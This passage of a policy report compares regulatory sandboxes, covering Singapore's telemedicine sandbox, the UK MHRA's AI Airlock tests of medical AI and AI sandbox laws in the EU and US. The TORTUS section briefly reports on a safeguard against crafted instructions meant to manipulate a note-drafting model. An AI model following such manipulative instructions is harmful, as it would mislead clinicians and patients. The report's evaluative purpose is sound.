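The ministry had designed the sandbox to find clinical risks and workable safeguards, which it did. The weakness was in monitoring providers as they grew. MaNaDr Clinic was subject to licence conditions by 2024, but the investigation started with complaints. The ministry could have required large providers to report each month how long their calls lasted and how many certificates each patient received. These figures would have made the pattern at MaNaDr Clinic hard to miss. Call length alone would be too easy to manipulate. The New Paper's *MaNaDr lapses a wake-up call to maintain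 ethical standards* reports that a medical director at the health group Fullerton Health told The Straits Times that staff could leave a recording running.

### The pandemic, sick leave and prices

The pandemic accounts for some of the growth in telemedicine. Use of MyDoc and Doctor Anywhere rose sharply in 2020, according to *Telemedicine Across the Globe* (2020), and the government extended subsidies to video consultations for some patients with chronic diseases. But MaNaDr's volume almost doubled between late 2022 and late 2023, after the worst of the pandemic.

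Demand for medical certificates fits the findings better. In April 2024, four months before it acted against MaNaDr Clinic, the ministry told doctors it had received feedback about excessive certificates, particularly after teleconsultations. It proposed stricter conditions for issuing them (The Straits Times, *Singapore MOH to tighten rules on MCs after feedback on doctors*, 2024). Patients can also fake an illness in person, as Puthucheary noted, but a video call saves them the journey and the wait.

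A clinic also has trouble spotting patients who collect medical certificates from several providers, because the national health record does not include certificates. Since October 2024 every certificate has had to show the name and registration number of the doctor who issued it. This makes doctors easier to trace, but it does not let one clinic see what another has issued.

MaNaDr's prices may also have encouraged short calls. The New Paper, citing The Straits Times, reports that MaNaDr's consultations started at $8.20 for one minute of video, with a charge for each extra minute. The founder of Pinnacle Family Clinic, a competitor that charges a fixed fee, argued that patients cut calls short when they pay by the minute. In its findings, the ministry blamed the clinic's culture and poor oversight and did not discuss prices.

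By January 2025 the ministry had investigated or was investigating eight telemedicine providers, some of them for inappropriate advertising. It had revoked MaNaDr Clinic's licence, briefly suspended another provider and given a third a stern warning. It had received 59 complaints about 20 telemedicine operators during 2024. Puthucheary said that misuse was to be expected in the early period of any new service, though the sandbox had opened almost seven years earlier.

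### The other participants

Doctor Anywhere and Speedoc both started in 2017 and were still operating when the ministry took action against MaNaDr Clinic. Doctor Anywhere had over a million users in Singapore and reported a slight fall in demand after the news broke. It was still operating in November 2026, when CNA's *Doctor Anywhere hit by data breach, clinical records 'not affected'* (2026) reported a leak of users' data. Speedoc had served about 180,000 patients by late 2024. WhiteCoat still had a medical adviser who spoke at the university's seminars in 2023 and 2024.

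Less is known about what happened to RingMD and MyDoc. When the ministry closed the sandbox, it thanked all 11 participants but did not name them in that statement, and it has not published how many later obtained a licence. It also did not name the other seven providers under investigation in January 2025, so some of them may be former participants.

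## The UK's AI Airlock: testing the rules for medical AI

Singapore had no licensing rule to exempt its telemedicine firms from, whereas Britain has rules for medical AI and its sandbox, the AI Airlock, exempts nobody from them. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, opened the Airlock in 2024 to find out where rules written for stable, predictable equipment fit AI badly. Eleven products have completed it. By early December 2026, most of the recommendations from the tests had led to drafts and promises at most.

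### No route to market

Software counts as a medical device in Britain if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The maker then has to show that it is safe and works as claimed. For higher-risk devices, an independent organisation called an Approved Body checks this evidence before the device is sold. Makers of the lowest-risk devices, known as Class I, mostly check their own evidence.

MHRA staff and outside experts advise participants in the AI Airlock and help them design and run tests of a regulatory problem that their product raises. Natasha Motsi, the programme's technical lead, writes in the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) that the scheme "is not a route to market". Participants still need ordinary approval afterwards.

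The tests need no exemptions because they don't affect patient care. In the pilot's hospital tests, the software ran on anonymised patient data alongside doctors, but nobody used its output to treat patients. In the second phase, "real-world" testing meant running the product on past or synthetic data. Participants therefore have no special terms that could lapse or become permanent. Any participant that sells its product must meet the full rules. The MHRA does not appear to have published how many of the 11 have since won approval.

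### Who took part and how the tests ran

The pilot ran from spring 2024 to March 2025. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the agency received 40 applications and accepted five, of which four finished. The Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026), a profile by an organisation that studies sandboxes, gives 36 applications. For the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, the agency accepted seven products from 51 applications. About three-quarters of those applications came from micro and small enterprises, and only 14% were for products already on the market.

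Each project starts with an assessment of the product and a search for gaps in the relevant laws, standards and guidance. The developer and the MHRA then write a test plan together. A test can use up to three settings: a workshop where regulators, doctors, patients and engineers work through scenarios, a controlled computer environment, and the real world.

Only three of the seven products in the second phase went beyond the workshop, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). The other four contributed data and problems for experts to discuss. The findings from those four help identify unclear rules but are weaker evidence of how the products behave.

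### What the pilot found

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline uses a large language model, the kind of AI that generates text, to answer medical questions. It first looks up passages in the official treatment guidelines. In a test of 436 questions, none of its answers contained made-up information, compared with 23 (about 5%) from a baseline model. By the same rule of thumb used for Singapore's teleconsultations, no errors in 436 answers is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.7%. At that rate, a hospital asking 1,000 questions a week would get about seven answers with made-up information. The MHRA concluded that guidance should encourage this lookup technique, and that monitoring after sale matters because such errors may be too rare to show up in testing.

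Philips used a language model to write 4,000 artificial radiology reports for testing other software, then tried using a language model to assess their quality. The model assessing the reports may share the errors of the model that wrote them, and so approve those errors. British device rules do not specify whether or how a manufacturer can use artificial data as evidence.

The Newton's Tree project monitored AI in use at two hospital sites and reviewed 180 reports there. At one site, it found a pattern of doctors relying too heavily on the software, partly because of tiredness and time pressure. The OncoFlow project tested ways of explaining the cancer treatments its software recommends, and the clinicians it surveyed called explanations "extremely important". This suggests that clinicians want explanations, but a survey cannot show whether explanations help them catch a wrong recommendation.

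### Notes that strayed beyond their purpose

The second phase included TORTUS, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. A device's intended purpose determines its class and how much evidence its maker needs. Without safeguards, about 39% of real-world notes showed signs of content outside TORTUS's intended purpose, such as material that went beyond recording the consultation and towards making a diagnosis. With safeguards on, 20% did.

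TORTUS had two safeguards. One removed invented content and worked in both the controlled and the real-world tests. The other, which blocked attempts to manipulate the model with crafted instructions, worked well in the controlled test but made no significant difference in the real-world one, because ordinary users were not trying to manipulate the model. A maker that had run only the controlled test would have overrated this second safeguard. The fall from 39% to 20% therefore probably came mainly from the first.

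Numan, a weight-loss service, raised a similar problem in its workshop. Participants were comfortable with general advice on diet and exercise. But they thought the product looked like a medical device once it also explained a patient's blood results and retained them over time, even though each feature seemed low-risk alone. The MHRA recommends that makers periodically review how features work together and not rely on disclaimers to keep a product outside the rules.

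The second phase also cast doubt on human review as a safeguard. TORTUS reached a precision of 0.989, so roughly 1% of what it recorded was wrong. Workshop participants expected doctors to check its output less carefully as they got used to its accuracy, and so to miss the remaining errors. The pilot's hospital monitoring had already found something similar. Some experts wanted fewer than one error in 100. Clinicians replied that they could not guarantee that accuracy in their own notes, so the fair comparison is with current practice, and it should consider how serious the errors are as well as how many there are.

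### Agreeing changes in advance

AI products often change after approval. Under the current rules, a maker must notify its Approved Body of a significant change and may need a new assessment. The guidance on what counts as significant is old and scattered, so makers and Approved Bodies decide many cases one by one.

Panakeia compared two versions of PANProfiler Colorectal, which analyses images of tumour tissue. It had cleaned up the data and improved the model for version 1.1, which performed better than version 1.0. The intended purpose, decision logic and risk class stayed the same, but current guidance did not make clear whether the update was significant. A cautious maker would resubmit the product, delaying an improvement, and others might release a change that deserved scrutiny.

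A predetermined change control plan lists the changes a maker expects to make, the tests each change must pass and the results that would stop it. The Approved Body examines the plan as part of the original approval. The maker can then make any listed change that passes its tests without another full assessment. A similar arrangement might have let Upstart update its credit model without waiting for the CFPB.

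NHS England developed such a plan in the Airlock for Safe Summarisation, which uses a language model to draft summaries when patients leave hospital. The plan covers four kinds of change: the instructions given to the model, the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring settings. Each has its own trigger, required evidence and human sign-off. The measures NHS England would track in daily use, including how often the tool invents facts or leaves things out, also determine whether a change can go ahead.

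Suppose the plan allows new instructions as long as no more than 1% of summaries contain an invented fact and at least 95% are complete. NHS England rewrites the instructions to make medicines easier to find. In a test on 2,000 past cases, 14 summaries (0.7%) contain an invented fact and 96% are complete. A clinician signs off the new version, and it goes into use without a new assessment. If monitoring later finds invented facts in 30 of 2,000 summaries (1.5%), NHS England restores the old instructions. If NHS England also wants the tool to recommend treatments, the plan doesn't apply, because that would change what the tool is for.

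The thresholds in this example would miss some dangerous changes. A new version could invent fewer facts overall but get more drug doses wrong, so a good plan has to set separate limits for serious errors. Safe Summarisation also found that a language model cannot be the only judge of another model's output, so clinicians have to check samples.

Classifying changes by their technical type doesn't work either. Replacing the underlying model may be a minor change if the new one comes from the same family, but a major one if it reasons differently. DeepX, which makes a tool for assessing possible skin cancers, explored whether a plan could allow it to gradually remove the step in which a clinician confirms the result. This wouldn't change the model, but it could change the device's risk and even its class. DeepX also asked whether a plan could cover retraining the tool if it turned out to work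 less well on some skin tones. The company would have to show that the fix didn't make results worse for other patients.

### What the evaluators heard

The MHRA hired a research agency, Woodnewton, to evaluate the second phase through interviews, observation and a survey. Participants were very satisfied with how the MHRA ran the programme and with the chance to talk openly to the regulator. They complained about time, paperwork and unclear terms. Some found the workshops too theoretical, or thought that those who knew the regulations best dominated them. The engagement lasted about six months, but the programme's technical experts wanted six to 12 months for testing alone.

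The most consistent concern was that the Airlock had not yet led to clearer guidance or policy. One participant said the "real value" would come only when it did. Woodnewton's evidence covers people's experiences of the scheme and their hopes for it. The MHRA's account of the evaluation omits the number of people surveyed and any comparison between participants and the 44 applicants the agency turned away.

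### How far the recommendations have gone

The second programme report makes 31 recommendations, 13 for the MHRA itself and the rest for manufacturers, Approved Bodies and the health system in general. The MHRA says on its web page *AI Airlock* that neither programme report is formal guidance, so nobody has to follow the recommendations.

The Airlock's findings have reached policy mainly through the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory group that the MHRA set up in September 2025. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and ministers accepted them all on 6 October, as the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports. The table shows what happened to the Airlock's main recommendations from both phases.

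| Airlock recommendation | Furthest point reached by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Put change control plans into law | Draft regulations |
| Publish guidance on those plans and on significant changes | Draft on managing changes promised by the end of December 2026 |
| Update guidance on which software is a device and on intended purpose | Consultation on qualifying and classifying AI devices due in 2027 |
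| Strengthen monitoring after sale | A central conclusion of the Commission and the theme of the Airlock's third phase |
| Set standards for artificial test data | A research report from a related programme |
| Set expectations for explaining AI output | Commission recommendations on transparency for device users |
| Publish guidance on performance measures for AI diagnostics | No separate commitment announced |
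| Make someone accountable for health AI that is not a device | No specific measure announced |

The Commission's aims relevant to transparency include user-centred design and clear information for device users, according to HTN, a health technology news site. The last row may still change, because the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) includes a chapter on responsibility across the health system. But the MHRA has no authority over products that are not devices, so another body would have to act.

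Change control plans have progressed furthest. The draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 would let software makers define certain future changes in an approved plan and then make them without repeated assessments. Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* and the law firm Latham & Watkins's *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* both describe this mechanism. The MHRA asked businesses about the likely effects in a survey, *Pre market medical devices regulation*, that closed on 19 June 2026. The government does not appear to have put the regulations before Parliament since.

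The provisions cover only devices that an Approved Body oversees. They leave out Class I devices and general diagnostic products, including PANProfiler, one of the products the Airlock used to study the problem.

The Airlock's influence on the draft is also doubtful. The MHRA had already published principles for change control plans. According to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026), the agency presented the idea to the Commission on 20 March 2026. The analysis for the three products with longer tests was still unfinished at that point, and the MHRA was still writing up the second phase when the draft regulations appeared. The tests may have influenced the details, but the agency has not linked any clause to a particular test.

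Stricter duties to monitor devices after sale took effect soon after the pilot closed, but legislators had already approved them, and the pilot based its workshop on the incoming requirements. The Airlock therefore has no confirmed case of regulatory learning yet, though the guidance due in December could be the first.

### Inspection practice in England, an exemption in Singapore

The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers in England, ran a sandbox in 2019 and 2020 that informed how it inspects services. It could apply the lessons by changing its own working methods, whereas the MHRA needs new legislation to give change control plans legal force. The result was narrower, though, because better inspections of a clinic do not change what the maker of its software must prove.

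Singapore exempts lower-risk AI software made by public hospitals from the rules themselves. Hospitals would lose this relief if the exemption ended, whereas Airlock participants have no such relief to lose. Companies with similar products do not qualify. Limiting the exemption to lower-risk software reduces the possible harm, but the TORTUS case shows that a product can take on riskier functions without its maker intending it.

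### The third phase

The MHRA opened applications for a third phase on 6 October 2026, the day ministers accepted the Commission's recommendations. The health department is providing £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029 (MHRA, *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare*, 2026). The new phase focuses on monitoring and managing devices after sale, and is open to academics as well as manufacturers. The longer funding should allow longer tests, since six months was too short for the earlier projects. A separate Airlock for mental health technology followed on 23 November (MHRA, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026).

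The government has also promised to explore staged authorisation, in which the NHS could use a promising AI tool earlier, under close supervision, while its maker gathers more evidence. This would give medical AI something like the FCA's restricted licences. The MHRA would then have to decide when to lift the limits on a tool that doctors already use and when to withdraw it, decisions it has so far avoided in the Airlock. The Commission also wants the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers, according to *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. A full timetable for the reforms is due by spring 2027.

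## What the eight cases have in common and where they differ

Three of the eight schemes clearly led to rules that now apply to every firm. None has formally given selected firms a permanent exemption, though South Korea's open-ended permits come close.

| Case | Did firms then face the full rules? | Did lessons change the rules for everyone? | Did exemptions become permanent? | Who produced the evidence |
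|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial sandbox | A majority of those with restricted licences by 2017; no later count | Weakly, through guidance on cryptoassets | No | The FCA; outside economists on fundraising |
| Upstart and Payactiv (US) | Yes, after leaving early | No | No | The CFPB and the two firms |
| EU pilot for blockchain securities | Not yet; permissions are still running | Not yet | Proposed, for any eligible firm | ESMA, partly from operators' reports |
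| South Korea | No published count | Yes, though the totals conflict | Open-ended in technology, capped in finance | Government bodies, the press and Startup Alliance |
| Emergent Energy (Great Britain) | Yes, for metering | Yes, for metering | No for metering; the trial on network charges can run to 2027 | Emergent, Elexon and Ofgem |
| Dutch energy experiments | Unclear under the new Energy Act | No | Undecided | The agency that granted the exemptions; consultants hired by the ministry |
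| Singapore telemedicine | Yes, if they still offered the service | Yes | No exemptions to extend | The health ministry and a university |
| UK AI Airlock | Yes, if they sell the product | None confirmed | No exemptions to extend | The MHRA and a research agency it hired |

In several schemes, many of the firms admitted never ran a test. Fewer than half of the services admitted to South Korea's financial sandbox had launched by early 2026, and only five of 14 Dutch exemption holders had started by 2021. *Regulatory Experimentation in Energy* (Schittekatte, Meeus and colleagues, 2020) reports that only two of Ofgem's first seven sandboxes had begun about three years after firms applied. The number of firms admitted is therefore a poor guide to how much a regulator could have learned.

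General rules also tend to come late. Singapore's licence and the Dutch Energy Act each arrived years later than first expected, and Emergent's metering rule took effect with a day to spare.

### The type of relief

The type of relief explains fairly well how hard a sandbox is to leave. Where the relief is advice, as in Singapore and the Airlock, the regulator has nothing to withdraw. A restricted licence pushes a firm towards full authorisation. Exemptions are hardest to end when they let a firm build a service that the ordinary rules do not allow, such as South Korea's mobile notices or the Dutch private networks.

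Emergent doesn't fit this pattern. It also had a derogation, but its trial could have ended without cutting anyone off, as Germany's refunds for smart-grid trials did. Whether customers would lose a service without the relief matters more than the relief's legal form.

The American cases are a different kind of exception. Upstart and Payactiv could have kept their protection longer, but gave it up because it applied only to the product they had described to the CFPB.

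The type of relief does not explain why rules changed in some cases and not in others. Singapore and the Airlock both offered advice, but only Singapore has turned lessons into binding requirements. Emergent and the Dutch associations both had exemptions from electricity rules, but only Emergent's trial led to reform.

The length of an exemption doesn't determine the outcome either. Schittekatte and colleagues argue that short exemptions limit unfairness to competitors and speed up learning, while long ones reassure investors. Emergent's experience supports both points, since its trial led quickly to a proposal but investors held back until the rule was permanent. The Dutch associations had ten-year exemptions, the longest that Schittekatte and colleagues compare, and still struggled to find money.

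### Who could change the rule, and by when

Rules were most likely to change where the body overseeing the test could also change the rule. Ofgem could approve Emergent's proposal itself. South Korean ministries made their early changes by decree, while projects that needed a vote in the National Assembly often waited. The MHRA needs legislation to give change control plans legal force, and the EU pilot cannot change without the approval of the Council and the Parliament.

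Morocco's central bank foresaw this problem and decided against a sandbox, according to the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2022). Most of the firms that approached it could already operate under existing law, and the others needed a change to the banking law. Because legislation was slow and uncertain, a firm might have passed its sandbox test and still been unable to trade freely.

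The Dutch projects had to deal with a ministry, its agency, the regulator, a local authority and a grid operator. Van der Waal and colleagues, cited by Schittekatte and colleagues, found that applicants sometimes persuaded one group of officials and then had to explain their plans again to others. The same researchers doubted in 2020 that the projects would influence the new energy law. The associations had no national body to speak for them, and the government had not consulted them on the draft successor decree.

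However, regulators that control a rule do not always change it in response to what they learn from a sandbox. The CFPB repeatedly reinterpreted federal lending rules on its own authority, but it made little use of what had happened under Payactiv's order. The FCA found that small insurers could not meet its entry requirements and responded by offering them earlier meetings.

Deadlines have a weaker record. EU law set dates for ESMA and the Commission to review the pilot, which led to a proposal to remove the time limit on permissions. Ofgem missed the target date for Emergent's rule. The end of Emergent's exemption mattered more, because it gave the company a reason to submit its proposal in time. South Korea's financial law gives firms a similar reason to act, because a firm that doesn't ask for a rule change loses its exemption on the original date.

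### Whether a permanent regime was already planned

A firm can leave a sandbox more easily if the regulator already offers or is preparing a licence it can move to. The FCA's firms could move to an existing ordinary licence, and Singapore's health ministry had announced a telemedicine licence when it opened its sandbox. The World Bank describes a similar path in Dubai, where the regulator wrote rules for automated financial advice while a firm called Sarwa tested its service, then gave Sarwa a full licence.

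But a planned regime may not include the firms that took part in the test. The Dutch government was drafting the Energy Act throughout the later years of the experiments, yet the act made no provision for the private networks. South Korea created a licence for trading shares in buildings, but Lucentblock, which had tested the idea, did not get one. By contrast, Emergent got a new metering rule after its trial, although nobody had planned one beforehand.

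Plans for reform can also prevent a test. Schittekatte and colleagues report that Ofgem turned down three or four early requests for exemptions from network charging rules because it was about to reform those rules. The Dutch cabinet dropped its wider scheme partly because it expected the Energy Act soon. In both cases officials gave up a chance to gather evidence for a reform they were preparing, although a test that finished after the reform would have been of little use.

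A planned regime therefore helps explain whether firms came under the full rules, but not whether the test improved those rules. Singapore's sandbox, for instance, influenced the conditions of the licence but not the decision to have one.

### Whether the test could answer a question

The Dutch experiments were too few and too varied to show whether private networks reduced the load on the grid, and nobody had measured the load beforehand. ESMA had no trading to study when it reviewed the EU pilot. In both cases, the regulator would probably have learned more from a larger and more uniform test.

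The size of a trial alone explains little about whether it led to new rules. Emergent's small trial changed a national rule, while South Korea's mobile notices reached a vast scale and the rules were still unfinished after four years. Emergent needed few customers because its trial asked a narrow question that could be answered largely by arithmetic.

Uniformity is more useful when regulators have to choose between several possible rules. In 2010 Italy's energy regulator invited companies to test three ways of organising public charging for electric cars. The local network company could run the chargers, one outside company could have exclusive rights to an area, or several could compete. Four projects went ahead, and all had to report every six months on how drivers used the chargers. Schittekatte and colleagues describe this as the most transparent of the three national schemes they compare.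 But the test did not settle the choice alone, because EU legislation later ruled out chargers run by network companies.

Thailand's central bank had eight financial institutions test the same technology, QR code payments, in its sandbox. Five left with approval to offer these payments to the public. The tests helped the bank and the industry agree on common standards. By the end of 2019, more than 3.7 million merchants accepted QR code payments. The World Bank cautions that this success depended on an existing national payment system.

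An, Wang and colleagues (2021) draw a similar lesson in *Innovative Regulatory Approaches with Focus on Experimental Sandboxes 2.0*, a casebook on energy schemes in ten countries. They argue that regulators learn less if they grant exemptions only when firms ask for them, because a firm has little interest in testing any rule except the one that suits its product. They base this advice on workshops with officials and researchers rather than a comparison of results, but it fits the Dutch experience well.

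No single explanation accounts for all eight cases. Four yes-or-no explanations can combine in 16 ways, so eight cases are too few to tell how much each one matters. In the clearest success, Emergent's metering rule, the question was narrow, the regulator could change the rule, and the exemption could safely end. Several of the other schemes had one or two of these features.

### Extension, privilege or general rule

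When special terms outlast their first deadline, the regulator may have extended an exemption for one firm, made a privilege permanent for a few, or changed the rule for everyone. The easiest way to tell these apart is to ask what happens if nobody acts further.

An extension to a fixed date, such as the one for Emergent's trial on network charges, expires on that date, so competitors know how long they will be at a disadvantage.

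An exemption becomes a permanent privilege when it continues for its holders while other firms must still follow the ordinary rule. South Korea's open-ended technology permits could become such privileges, though competitors can apply for their own permits.

Canada's crypto trading platforms are a clearer example from outside the eight cases. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, quotes Sarro's finding that provincial regulators kept using sandbox tools to oversee the platforms "long after these firms' (nominal) exit", so a firm could leave the sandbox on paper and keep its own set of rules. This differs from the usual assumption, which Sarro (2025) sets out in *Sandbox Fictions*, that a firm tests its product under tailor-made interim rules and the regulator then works out how to adapt the general ones.

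In Canada, terms set for an individual firm can last for years. The CSA, the umbrella body for Canada's provincial and territorial securities regulators, lists a 2016 decision for AngelList, an online platform for investing in start-ups. Regulators amended the decision in 2018, 2019 and 2023, so AngelList was still operating under its own terms more than six years after entering the sandbox. The list does not show whether the amendments loosened or tightened those terms.

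A general rule, such as the one on Emergent's metering method, also continues, but it leaves nobody with special terms.

The Commission's proposal for the EU pilot falls between a privilege and a general rule, because any eligible firm could apply but conventional markets would stay under the old rules. Schittekatte and colleagues describe a similar earlier arrangement, in which 12 of the 28 EU countries in 2013 did not make wind and solar producers pay when their output differed from what they had scheduled. After the technology matured, a 2019 EU regulation ended most of these exemptions.

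Lawmakers can therefore withdraw open-ended relief, even from a whole industry. This was probably easier with wind and solar power because producers could keep their plants running and pay the new charges, whereas a securities platform built around an exemption might have to close if it lost that exemption.

### Who paid for each ending

Firms bore most of the burden when rules came late. Emergent could not attract investors while it waited, and Lucentblock built a business but then failed to get a licence for it. On the Dutch private networks, mostly volunteer board members took on the work of an energy company. Upstart's exit was less of a burden because, although the company lost its legal protection, it no longer had to report to the CFPB.

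Harms to customers and bystanders are harder to trace. Residents who were not Emergent's customers temporarily lost power during its proving test. In Singapore, employers presumably paid for some of the unjustified sick leave that followed very short video calls. Sarro found that Canadian regulators mostly acted on risks that resembled familiar ones, or waited until consumers had suffered serious harm. The World Bank reports that no country had recorded a consumer complaint against a sandbox firm, but the reason may be poor records as much as good conduct.

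The harm to rivals depends on whether they can get the same terms. Schittekatte and colleagues add that the distortion grows with the size of the favoured firm and the scope and duration of its exemption. By that test, Emergent did little harm because it was limited to 2,000 customers, while South Korea's financial exemptions are more worrying because established financial institutions hold most of them.

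Italy later avoided choosing between firms through what its regulator calls "pilot regulation", a temporary rule that applies to everyone who meets set criteria. One such rule let companies combine many small power plants and electricity users and offer their flexibility to the grid operator. By early 2019, almost 830 megawatts of these combined units had qualified. But open access does not guarantee that firms will take part. Australia's first financial sandbox let any eligible firm start a test by notifying the regulator, but its conditions were so restrictive that only one firm used it in the first seven months.

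Running a sandbox takes up regulators' staff time. Allen cites a 2019 UN-backed report in which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. According to a blog post accompanying the CGAP-World Bank's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019), a sandbox could cost more than $1 million.

Some of that money could achieve more if spent on advice. Singapore's financial regulator gave guidance to about 140 firms in connection with its sandbox, and 75% of applicants either withdrew or could go ahead without entering it. Ofgem had the same experience in its first two rounds. But advice would not have been enough for Emergent, which needed an exemption from specific clauses.

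### How strong the evidence is

These eight cases are not a representative sample, because they include only documented schemes, and a regulator is more likely to write up a scheme that attracted firms or changed a rule. Schemes that closed quietly are probably missing, so the overall share of sandboxes that lead to reform may be lower than the three in eight here.

Most of the evidence also comes from people with an interest in the result. Regulators want to show that their sandboxes were worthwhile, and firms want favourable rules. The OECD recommends independent evaluators for large or complex schemes and advises regulators to collect baseline data before a test begins. It notes that regulators and firms normally draw up test plans in strict confidence, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a test met its original aims.

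Only the UK financial sandbox has studies that compare firms inside and outside it, and they measure fundraising, survival and patents. Allen, a long-standing critic of sandboxes, argues that such data cannot show whether regulation improved or whether anyone besides the firms benefited. She is right about the statistics, but documents can provide some of the missing evidence. Ofgem's decision letter, for example, links a particular trial to a particular rule.

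Allen also points out that regulators learn nothing from a sandbox about firms that designed their products to comply from the start, or about firms that claim the rules don't apply to them. Naver, which launched card payments in South Korea without an exemption, is in the second group. A regulator that studied only sandbox firms would have missed Naver, one of the most important companies in that market.

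Firms are difficult to track after they leave a sandbox. Dardykina (2025), in *Is There Enough Sand in the Sandbox?*, set out to compare the turnover, staff numbers and profits of about 30 companies before and after they took part in European financial sandboxes. She had to abandon the comparison because too many figures were missing from the business database she used. Supervisors had not tracked the companies' finances either.

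Political events also make it harder to tell what the sandboxes changed. The CFPB's position on earned wage access changed with its leadership, and the wider rights in the Dutch Energy Act came largely from an EU directive, so either change could have happened without any sandbox tests.

### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

The broadest check is an early 2019 survey by CGAP and the World Bank. About 50% of regulators reported that live tests had led them to change regulations, and 36% reported that they had given firms full authorisation. The 50% figure is close to the result for the eight schemes here, three of which clearly changed general rules, with the FCA's as a weaker fourth example.

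The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The survey went to 62 financial regulators and only 31 replied, some of them incompletely. The published percentages for the three outcomes, 50, 36 and 7, match 7, 5 and 1 out of 14 regulators, or 14, 10 and 2 out of 28. If there were only 14, one different answer would have moved a result by seven percentage points. The regulators also judged for themselves whether a test had caused a change. In interviews, some policymakers credited the changes to their conversations with firms, which they could have had without a sandbox.

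The World Bank's review states that sandbox tests showed Upstart was complying with lending law, but the CFPB wrote in 2022 that it had never done the analysis needed to decide this. This is a reason for more caution, because a reader who relied on the review would count Upstart as a success even though the regulator had reached no conclusion.

Academic reviews do not resolve the question. *Regulatory sandbox as a frontier for innovation and sustainability* covers 40 articles from 2020 to 2024 and favours sandboxes, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about their ultimate benefit. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes a "dearth of empirical research" on whether they work.

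Much of the optimism about sandboxes rests on the same few studies, and repeating their findings adds no new evidence. For example, the Datasphere Initiative's *How Sandboxes Drive Innovation and Smarter Regulation* opens its case with the fundraising gain that Cornelli and colleagues found in the UK sandbox, but Hellmann and colleagues did not find that gain.

The survey is least informative about what happens after firms leave a sandbox. 52% of regulators said they gave firms temporary waivers from full licensing but required full authorisation at the end of the test. This figure doesn't show how many firms went on to meet that requirement, and Canada's crypto platforms show that firms can go years without meeting it.

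## AI sandbox proposals and what the record implies for frontier models

Current AI sandbox laws and bills range from tests that must finish before a product goes on sale to waivers companies can renew for up to ten years. The EU's AI Act is law, while the two main US proposals, the SANDBOX Act and the AI provisions of the CLARITY Act, are still bills. None is specific to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, but some could cover products built on it.

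### The EU AI Act: an exit report and no exemption

The AI Act sets requirements according to risk. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker needs a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other states. A company agrees a plan with the authority, then develops and tests its system for a limited time before putting it on the market. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaching the act. It remains liable for any damage the test causes to other people, and the authority can suspend a test if its risks cannot be reduced.

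When the test ends, the authority writes an exit report. The bodies that assess the product must take the report into account favourably and speed up their work "to a reasonable extent". But the report does not have the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation*, which summarises draft rules from December 2025. The company therefore comes under the full rules with some of the paperwork done, and loses only its protection from fines.

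The act sets no maximum length for a test. *Article 58*, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the length to suit the project's complexity and scale, and lets the authority extend it. A long extension matters less under the act than in South Korea because the product is not yet on sale.

The act does less to turn lessons from tests into better rules. National authorities must publish annual reports with lessons and, where relevant, recommendations for revising the act. However, an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, and even the European Commission needs the company's consent to read it. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) argue in *MARLA* that regulators learn from tests only if they set objectives beforehand, keep negative results, report evidence in comparable form and have a way to use it in guidance or rules. One of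 them works at the European AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI. The act only partly meets the last condition, because the Commission must consider the annual reports "where appropriate" but need not decide whether to change anything.

Most of the system is not yet in place. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act and moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. According to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities were both late. In April 2026 the Commission had still not adopted the detailed sandbox rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The same briefing warns that companies might pick the least strict national sandbox. That would affect the whole EU, because taking part in one country's sandbox must have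 the same legal effects in all the others.

### The SANDBOX Act: two years, renewable to ten

The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), which Senator Ted Cruz introduced on 10 September, would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for a waiver from federal agencies' rules and guidance in order to test an AI product or offer it to consumers temporarily. The agency responsible for a rule would have 90 days to decide, or 120 if it asked for more time. If the agency missed the deadline, OSTP's director would presume that it did not object. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the director, who could overrule the decision.

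A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for two years each time. The director would have to renew it unless relevant information or circumstances had materially changed, or the company had broken its agreement and could not fix the breach. The company's last report on benefits, risks and incidents would be due only 30 days before the waiver expired, which leaves little time to study it.

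The director could end a waiver early only if the company broke its agreement and failed to correct the problem, normally within 30 days. The agreement would need its own stopping conditions to cover a product that turned out to be dangerous even though the company had kept to every term. By contrast, the CFPB could withdraw Upstart's first no-action letter for any reason.

Applicants would have to confirm that they will follow all the ordinary rules once their waivers end. A company that stopped during the first two years would also have to report on how it had protected consumers, but the bill requires no such report when a waiver expires. The programme would end 12 years after OSTP sets it up, so only waivers granted in its first two years could run for the full ten. OSTP could set it up a year after the bill passes. *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly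 advance deployment of AI*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, instead counts the 12 years from the bill's passage.

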